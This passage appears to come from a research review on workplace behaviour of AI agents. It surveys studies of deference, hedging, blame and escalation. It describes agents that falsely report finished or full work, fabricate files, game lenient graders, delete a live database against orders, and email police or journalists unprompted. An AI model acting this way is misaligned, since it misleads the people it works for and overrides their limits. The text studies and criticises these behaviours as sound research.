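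A role description can change a model's behaviour even without payments. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) had older models act out Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. On average, GPT-4o's teacher continued to level 29.4, but it stopped at level 5.5 when the prompt described the teacher as extremely agreeable. Agreeable human participants gave stronger shocks, whereas the model seems to have treated "agreeable" as meaning "kind".

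Job titles also affect the agent at the top. According to *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, the four non-Anthropic models used coercion more often when cast as another agent's manager than as its peer. Specialised roles can also produce something like office politics. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consultancy and software tasks. Anthropic reports that on the consultancy tasks, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. A single agent almost always took the ethical concerns into account.

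Each agent may have done only the job its prompt described and treated everything else as someone else's responsibility. This is a narrower explanation than the one the emails alone might suggest, which is that the agents had learned from real companies to freeze out critics. A commentator who ran a similar experiment, described in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, also found that models rarely went beyond their job descriptions.

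### Following the majority

People at work also give in to groups of their peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. It tests six recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten sentences with a missing word.

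Each model filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose between words on its own, and again after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it favoured less. The table shows how much more often the models picked that word when ten others had supposedly chosen it.

| Word that the others chose instead of the model's favourite | Average increase |
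|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote by itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

For the first kind of word, the increase ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. With just one other participant, the average increase was 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference.

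The participants had no rank, so this isn't deference. It isn't clearly a fault either, because when two words fit a sentence equally well, following other people's choices is a reasonable way to decide. Some of the effect may not be social. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an answer can sway a model, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou didn't test mentioning an answer without attributing it to a group.

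A majority can have more influence when the task requires judgement. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight models in senior roles and varied the material their subordinates supplied. In one role, an agent acted as the area chair of a scientific conference and recommended whether to accept a paper. A second agent, the program chair, then made the final decision. Three reviewers gave vague arguments for the wrong decision, and a fourth gave specific arguments for the right one, meaning the decision the real conference had made.

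The final decision followed the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases, ranging from 20 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 per cent for GLM-5.3. Models that read only the paper also disagreed with the real decision 31 per cent of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 points. When the prompt spelled out the chairs' duties, including a warning against just counting votes, the rate fell to 28 per cent and the majority's added effect disappeared. The habit is probably not deep, at least in this task, since a few lines of instruction removed it.

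The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of these 944 cases. It may have been deferring to the area chair's recommendation, but it also read the paper and all the reviews, and apparently ran on the same model as the area chair, so the two might have agreed anyway.

In another role, the agent was a judge who read the arguments of both sides' lawyers and then wrote a ruling. Xie and colleagues planted a false statement about the case's history in one lawyer's argument and kept the official record correct. Only 2.9 per cent of rulings repeated the error as fact, but under the ordinary prompt just 9 per cent pointed out that the lawyer was wrong. Most of the others stated the correct fact without comment or left the matter out.

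Without special instructions, models acting as judges corrected a lawyer's error in an average of 9 per cent of rulings, but they differed widely, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 53 per cent. A judge might leave out the correction to avoid threatening the lawyer's face in public, or because the error doesn't affect the ruling. Stating the judge's duties raised the average to 25 per cent, so the omissions depended at least partly on what the models treated as part of the job.

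### An AI shopkeeper under pressure

There is little public evidence from ordinary companies, and the fullest account of an agent yielding to real staff comes from an AI company. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers in Slack. Staff talked it into numerous discount codes and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

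Claudius had been told to make money, and the employees had no authority over it, but it gave in to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. That would explain the behaviour even if the model had learned none of it from office email.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and said all financial decisions needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

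Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and a senior title didn't make that model much stricter. Anthropic thought the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer helped more than having a chief executive. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in a passage that Xie and colleagues quote, reports a similar result from experiments in game development, where adding a "CEO hierarchy" prompt "did not make much difference".

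Claudius could also be confused about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. This is closer to gullibility than to deference, because Claudius accepted a false story about who the boss was rather than obeying a boss.

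Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also quickly manipulated an agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Some agents in the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* complied with people who weren't their owners. In all these trials, people were trying to make the agent misbehave, so the results show that pressure can work, but not how often it would work for ordinary staff.

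Newer models aren't always accommodating. In a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 made a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The customers in the simulation weren't Anthropic's staff, and the model was different, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) also describes a constructed scenario in which Claude overruled a fictional chief executive and helped an employee report a safety concern.

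These results don't fit a fixed habit of deferring to superiors, because Claude gave in to colleagues with no authority but defied a chief executive. Models may soon manage people too. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at a café run by Andon Labs advertised a barista's job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, and that another agent hired two full-time workers for a shop. If they do, researchers will be able to study whether such agents give in to the people they manage.

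### Hedging as doubt and as protection

A hedge is useful when it helps the reader judge how far to trust a claim. If an engineer has ruled out two of three possible causes, "it's probably the cache" is an accurate report. In the invented outage thread, the engineer's "may be an issue" only protects her and her manager.

The wording is the same whether or not a hedge reflects doubt, but a record of outcomes can separate the two cases. Suppose an agent diagnoses 200 faults and hedges on half of them. If 70 per cent of its hedged diagnoses are right and 95 per cent of its plain ones are, the hedges mark the less reliable diagnoses. If both are right 95 per cent of the time, the reader learns nothing about the fault from the hedges. The agent may still be hedging to be polite or to have an excuse if it is wrong.

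*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of hedging under a manager. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. One team's manager could reject work and order up to two revisions, while the other's could only comment. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

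Reports from the teams with a powerful manager contained 5.03 hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words, against 3.30 for the other teams. That is 53 per cent more, but only about two extra hedges in a report of about 1,040 words. The whole difference appeared after the first draft. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88 per cent of the text, softened some claims and added qualifications.

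A panel of five models rated the hedged reports slightly less useful and less clear. Two human readers compared 20 pairs and showed no clear preference. They chose the report from the team without a powerful manager in 21 of the 39 comparisons that weren't ties.

Agachan and colleagues interpret the pattern as sycophantic compliance, in which the writer hedges more without rethinking the analysis. They may be right, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the manager's rank from the effect of being asked to revise, because the other teams never revised anything. A polite request from an equal might have had the same effect. The writer could also see a critic's notes on which claims the customer reviews supported, and softening an unsupported claim is good practice. As Agachan and colleagues acknowledge, counting hedging words can't distinguish justified doubt from evasion.

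The writers may have learned to hedge from office messages, since Enron's subordinates also hedged more than their superiors, but the first drafts don't settle whether they did. Those drafts contained no more hedges than the other teams' reports, but the writers' instructions were identical in both kinds of team, and a writer may have had no sign of the manager's power until the first order to revise. A better test would give the writer the same criticism from "your manager" or "a colleague", sometimes with evidence and sometimes without. Extra hedging after the manager's unsupported criticism would suggest deference, while extra hedging only when there was evidence would suggest careful writing.

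Models also remove hedges they should keep. In the third role that Xie and colleagues tested, an agent chaired a parliamentary committee and summarised written evidence. Two witnesses each stated two limitations of their main claim, such as a small sample or provisional results. When the agents cited such a claim, they left out both limitations 47 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 20 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 65 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. A manager who read only such a summary would take a provisional finding as settled.

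The loss of limitations may have nothing to do with rank, since any summary leaves things out and Xie and colleagues didn't compare the chairs with agents that had no senior role. Instructions again made a difference. Among claims that an agent cited under both prompts, the share that lost both limitations fell from 46 to 33 per cent when the prompt listed the chair's duties. The exact rates depend on who judges the loss, since three human annotators who checked a sample gave figures from 14 to 85 per cent.

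## Do models admit mistakes and escalate problems?

An agent that leaves out a witness's limitations overstates someone else's claim. Agents also report on their own work, including the parts that went wrong, and the reader often knows about that work only from the report.

When its work fails, an agent can admit the failure, conceal it, blame someone or something else, or escalate the problem to a person. The engineer in the invented outage thread tried all four. Each response needs to be measured separately. An agent can also go wrong by overdoing honesty or caution.

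| Response | How researchers measure it | Error in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting | Compare the agent's report with the log of what it did | Apologising for work that was correct |
| Concealing | Count reports that claim more than the log supports, or omit a failure | Listing so many trivial faults that the reader misses the serious one |
| Blaming | Compare the stated cause with the true one, or ask about the same failure from two points of view | Taking the blame for someone else's mistake |
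| Escalating | Plant problems that only a person can resolve, and count the useful and useless questions | Asking about everything |

Blame also differs from responsibility. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories in which an excuse can reduce a person's blame while the person remains responsible. An engineer who writes "My change caused the outage, but the release tool let it through without a test" accepts responsibility and adds a mitigating fact. The engineer would be shifting blame only if that fact were false or the message left out the engineer's own change.

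### Unfinished work reported as finished

Employees sometimes hide problems from their superiors, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents do the same to their users. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a file that the agent couldn't open. They counted a case as deception when

`Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)`

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of its actions. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report looks like success but the record shows failure.

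When the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the problem in 27.5 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model. Kimi K2 did so in 97.5 per cent. In another test, the agent couldn't read the requested file but could read a similarly named one beside it. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so 90 per cent of the time. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it and reported a successful download.

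These are 2025 models with sabotaged tools. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on tasks they could finish. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and explain how it had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's context window. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and 80.4 per cent of the reports from those runs were misleading. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100 per model, for five of the models.

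| Model | Left files unread | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |

The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file after seeing one line unique to it. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The unread files probably caused the extra misses, and the false claim removed the reader's reason to look again.

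Similar errors turn up in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026) compared the logs with 435 reports that agents had written for real developers. Of these reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was still unmet.

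Not all of these errors make the agent look good. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. A person who did that would seem careless rather than evasive, and carelessness may also explain some of the overstated successes. After a challenge, the disputed claims took an average of 4.3 more user messages to sort out.

Agents seem to correct themselves mainly when someone complains. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately, and this share grew over time while the overall rate of episodes fell. Only 9.33 per cent of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and 91.49 per cent of those resolutions required the developer to correct the agent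 explicitly. However, the study included only problems that a developer objected to, so it would miss any mistake that an agent admitted and fixed before anyone complained.

### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers both laboratory tests and everyday use. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the card gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 100 file reviews in the test by Smyth and colleagues. A model may describe its code honestly and still be careless about which files it has read, so one low score doesn't establish that it admits failures in general.

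Anthropic also examined 886 real sessions from its own offices. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, lists recurring faults, including guesses presented as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic later wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low. An employer could give such an instruction without bad intent, for example to keep customers calm during an outage.

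Other developers acknowledge the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic. They also cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without checking them. In that case, the agent that writes the final report may be unaware of a failure rather than hiding it.

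### Who gets the blame

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models for this bias with 200 invented failures whose causes were deliberately unclear. Half involved a human user and an agent, and half involved one agent that planned and another that carried out the plan. Each model judged every case twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, choosing each time between a fault in the agent and an outside cause, such as vague instructions. The table shows how often each model chose the outside cause.

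| Model | Human user involved, judged as the agent | Human user involved, judged as auditor | Only agents involved, judged as the agent | Only agents involved, judged as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |

Every model blamed outside causes more when it judged its own failure, but GPT-5.1's answers depended more on who else was involved. In the agent's position, it blamed itself in 95 per cent of the cases with a human user and 45 per cent of the cases with another agent. Since the causes were meant to be unclear, 95 per cent looks like too much self-blame. At work, such a model might accept a manager's mistake as its own and then blame another agent for the next mistake. However, the cases with users and those with agents used different stories, all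 written by GPT-5.1, so some of the gap may come from the writing.

A false accusation can also be a simple misdiagnosis. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked agents working in a chain where a defect had entered. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in the chain in 95 per cent of cases, wherever the defect had really entered. Agents could leave the answer blank but did so for only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the problems they escalated. The researchers tested whether agents were trying to clear themselves and rejected that explanation. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise reports that models are poor at finding the earliest mistake behind a team's failure. A fair test of blame-shifting should therefore first check whether the model can find the true cause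 when it has nothing at stake.

Models may favour themselves less than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares humans and agents in a game played in pairs. Players rated their own share of the credit after a success and their own share of the blame after a loss. The gap between credit and blame was smaller for the agents, but they also used a narrower range of the rating scale, which would shrink the gap even if they were as biased as people.

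### Apologies and false confessions

Models often apologise for a claim without withdrawing it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions in seven fields and challenged their answers with objections such as "That's completely false." The models apologised in 33 per cent of 32,340 replies, but in 59 per cent of those apologies they kept the original claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. The researchers challenged correct and incorrect answers alike, so a low rate of abandoning claims isn't necessarily better. A model that apologises for a correct answer may also lead the user to think it was wrong.

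A model can also admit its main mistake but be wrong about whether it can be undone. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. Lemkin posted the agent's replies on X. It admitted the deletion, called it a catastrophic failure and said that it had panicked. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but the standard rollback worked when he tried it. Lemkin said that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

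The agent's admission of the deletion was accurate and useful, but its statement about the rollback could have led Lemkin to give up on recoverable data. A person might explain such an act by saying "I panicked", but there is no public evidence that this describes what happened inside the model.

Agents can also take on other people's mistakes without lying to protect anyone. *XYEval* (2026) found that when users gave misleading advice, agents more than doubled how often they presented the suggestion as their own, with phrases such as "My proposed fix". If a manager's bad idea fails, the agent's notes may then show it as the agent's idea, and anyone who reads them later could blame the agent instead of the manager.

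### Telling users that they did nothing wrong

Assistants also affect how people judge their own responsibility. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community judged that the poster had behaved badly, the models still sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder reports an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

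Some of the test statements could have come from an office, such as a plan to lie about when documents had been sent. The models were tested on a set of 6,560 harmful or dishonest actions, and 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an affirming or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people talked with an affirming or a less affirming model about a conflict from their own lives.

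| Effect of affirming replies | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference. Participants also trusted the affirming replies more and rated them higher. An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that the effect arose partly because the affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

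The experiments compared two kinds of advice, so they don't show whether people would have behaved better with no assistant. They also measured what people said they would do, mostly in private conflicts. The result still matters for offices, because two colleagues who each ask the same assistant about a missed deadline could both come away more certain that the other should apologise.

### Asking for help at the right time

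An agent that lacks information should ask for it, but an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both errors with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed three to five necessary facts from each task or made them ambiguous or contradictory, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Most gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. The score combines two rates:

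`Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps it resolved by asking. If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80 per cent but its precision is 8 per cent, and its score is only 14.5 per cent.

| Model, database tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
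|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The GPT models mostly asked too few questions, while Gemini found more of the planted gaps but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2 per cent of the gaps, and only 26.3 per cent of Claude's questions were relevant. The count of irrelevant questions may be too high, because it included sensible questions about anything other than a planted gap. The pass rates also exaggerate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that an agent could hardly ever solve without asking. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested.

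The right amount of escalation depends on what mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that has probability p of being right. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, where c_w is the cost of a mistake, while escalating costs c_ℓ in a person's time. The agent should escalate when

`p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w`

If a mistake costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75 per cent.

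DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. For two sizes of Qwen3.5, it was 56 and 81 per cent. The basic test didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an employer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could, without intending to, sharply reduce the number of problems that reach a person.

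Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from real use, based on 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13 per cent) and to get approval (11 per cent). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The published reasons don't include telling the user about a mistake, so the figures are better evidence of how Claude asks questions than of how it reports bad news.

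In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents kept a reporting duty 99.0 per cent of the time when it applied to their final reply. When the duty applied during the task, they included a required status sentence 43.7 per cent of the time and a required machine-readable report 57.4 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore write a complete final report and still fail to warn anyone of a problem while there was time to act.

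TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company released in late 2024, gave an early example of an agent mishandling a request for help. The best model originally tested completed 24 per cent of the 175 tasks. In one task, the agent couldn't find the colleague it needed in the company chat, so it renamed another user to match. Stronger models have long since replaced that model, but the example shows a lasting difficulty with such tests, which is that a count of messages sent would record a request for help even if the right person never received it.

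### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

Agents can also escalate too far. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in tests involving serious wrongdoing, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of a system or emailed journalists and the police when a prompt told it to take initiative and it had suitable tools. Anthropic warned that a model with partial or misleading information could make false accusations.

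Later that year, in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied several model families and found that their rates of whistleblowing differed widely. Agents reported wrongdoing more often when the prompt urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. So an agent with no obvious alternative may write to a regulator when it would otherwise have reported the problem inside the company.

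These cases were constructed to involve flagrant misconduct, and often invited the model to act boldly, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would treat a doubtful expense claim. They do show that these models don't always stay silent, and that a high rate of escalation isn't always desirable. A useful test would include innocent records that look suspicious and would count the false reports.

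### Data, rewards and permissions

An agent that hides a failure may have learned to do so from people's messages or from a grader that rewarded apparent success, or it may have had no clear way to report the failure. The evidence is better for the last two explanations because researchers can change a reward or a prompt more easily than a model's training text.

A grader can reward a false explanation, as in the outage task, and it can also be fooled. If it gives 1 for a report of success that it accepts and 0 for an admission of failure, and it accepts one false report in five, false reports earn 0.2 on average and training favours them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) shows that this could easily happen, because models used as judges took confident closing messages as evidence that an agent had finished. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained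 to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge model without making it more accurate.

When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, its questions improved and it solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. This shows that rewards can change how an agent seeks help, but not that they caused the original failure to ask.

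Models conceal some failures because they haven't been given explicit permission to report them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes tests in which agents stated a value that their tools hadn't returned, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. They mostly did this when nothing in the tool's response marked it as a failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a way to report failure cut the dishonest answers by a factor of about ten. A strong disposition to conceal would probably be harder to reduce.

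That result seems to conflict with the findings of Guo and colleagues. Their broken tools often did return error messages, but the agents still hid the failures, and adding instructions to the prompt helped only a little. The required answer format may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues found more concealment when the task demanded a strict format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which leaves no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. An office form with no box for "I couldn't do this" might have the same effect on an agent.

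The evidence that these behaviours come from training data is mostly indirect, because none of the experiments changed how much office mail a model was trained on. Li and colleagues suggest that models' bias about blame comes from human writing, but they didn't vary the writing. Models' tendency to blame themselves when dealing with human users also doesn't look copied from self-serving employees, and training to be agreeable would explain it at least as well. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were presumably trained on similar text, yet their escalation thresholds are 38 points apart, so something other than the choice of text probably matters a great deal.

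## What can developers do with such data?

A developer has to decide which habits are bad before it can screen office messages for them. Developers want some deference, because an agent that never deferred would be useless at work and possibly dangerous.

### What developers ask of their models

Three developers have published rules that cover this. Anthropic released its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024, and the table uses the late 2025 version. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026. The Microsoft column follows a consultant's close reading of the code, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026). An operator is a business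 that builds a product on the model.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions come first | Anthropic's, then operators', then users', with some protections for users that operators can't remove | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' | The code, then operators' policies, then users' preferences |
| Disagreement | Point out a plan that looks mistaken, then respect the decision; openly refuse serious wrongs | Raise the concern briefly, then respect the decision | Fail at the task if success would seriously violate the code |
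| Mistakes | Be honest about what was and wasn't done, and about errors | Tell users about errors they would reasonably want to know of | Don't obscure records of actions or hide information from human auditors |
| Stopping | Don't undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct the model; objecting openly is allowed | Don't evade shutdown; stop when the agreed period of work ends | Never resist interruption or shutdown; don't restart past an agreed stopping point without new permission |

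All three companies want their models to defer on decisions, especially the decision to stop, but not on facts. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), Microsoft's draft forbids deceptive ways of escaping human oversight and requires any sub-agent to honour shutdown instructions too.

Anthropic's standard of honesty is stricter than ordinary office manners because it rules out even white lies. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by thezvi, includes a view that many office workers would share: white lies aren't acceptable, but people sometimes have to tell them anyway. It also quotes someone who finds "someone told me" almost always more polite than naming the person, unless the name matters and the speaker is free to use it. Leaving out the name saves face without lying, so a developer might want a model to learn that habit from office mail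 without also learning to tell white lies.

Microsoft's draft is also relevant to old messages that an agent reads while it works. Hennis reports that files, web pages and tool outputs carry no authority by default. If the agent finds "No need to take this upstairs" in last year's chat, it should treat the sentence as a record of what a manager once wanted, not as an order.

These rules state what developers intend, and models don't always comply. Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its other recent models to say something false when instructed to. Microsoft isn't yet training models on its draft. It plans a revised version towards the end of the year, which will guide development from 2027.

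### One outage, four instructions

Suppose an AI agent takes the engineer's place in the invented outage, and its untested change broke the order page. The manager tells it to undo the change, but the agent thinks a patch would be quicker. It should say so once and then undo the change. The manager then says, "Don't discuss the cause with the client until I've confirmed it." The agent can accept this too, because it can truthfully tell the client, "We're investigating and will update you by noon."

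Then the manager writes, "Tell them it's the hosting provider," which is false. The agent should defer to the manager on when to tell the client the cause, because the manager has the authority to decide that, but it shouldn't lie about what the cause was. It should refuse, tell the manager why, and offer an honest message instead.

If the manager replies, "Then stop. I'll write to the client myself," the agent should stop, even though it can guess what the manager will write. Its own log must still give the true cause. It could also tell the head of operations if the employer has given it a channel for such concerns. Emailing the client behind the manager's back would be unauthorised whistleblowing, which Anthropic asks Claude to treat as more or less ruled out for now, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust the model's judgement about when it would be right.

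"OK, will do" is a good answer to an order to undo a change but a bad answer to an order to blame the hosting provider. A developer who screens messages by wording alone will treat the two answers alike.

### Filtering messages by trait score

The simplest intervention is to score every message for a trait, using the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it, and remove the highest-scoring messages before training. Runjin Chen and colleagues tested this kind of score in 2025 on real conversations between people and chatbots. Models fine-tuned on the conversations that scored highest for sycophancy became more sycophantic than models fine-tuned on random ones, even after another model removed the openly sycophantic examples. Many of the high-scoring conversations contained requests for romantic role play, which a person searching for flattery might well have ignored.

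Other results are less encouraging. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy, and Wu and colleagues found that a model can learn a belief from text that shows few obvious signs of it. They rated each training sentence by how easily a reader could infer the belief behind it, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the more obvious or the less obvious half. Training on the less obvious half shifted the model only 4.3 percentage points less than training on the more obvious half, and about the same proportion of the shift carried over to other kinds of question. A filter that catches blatant grovelling might therefore leave much of the effect in place.

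Filters also remove a lot of harmless text when the harmful habit is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of a million messages show the habit, and a filter catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It removes 135,000 messages, 95,000 of them harmless, and misses 10,000 harmful ones.

Removing single messages can make a thread worse. In the outage thread, a filter for deference would probably remove the manager's instruction and "OK, will do" but keep the message about the hosting provider, which contains no deference. The model would then train on a thread in which an engineer helpfully reports a supplier's fault. Removing the whole thread avoids this problem but loses the engineer's honest confession.

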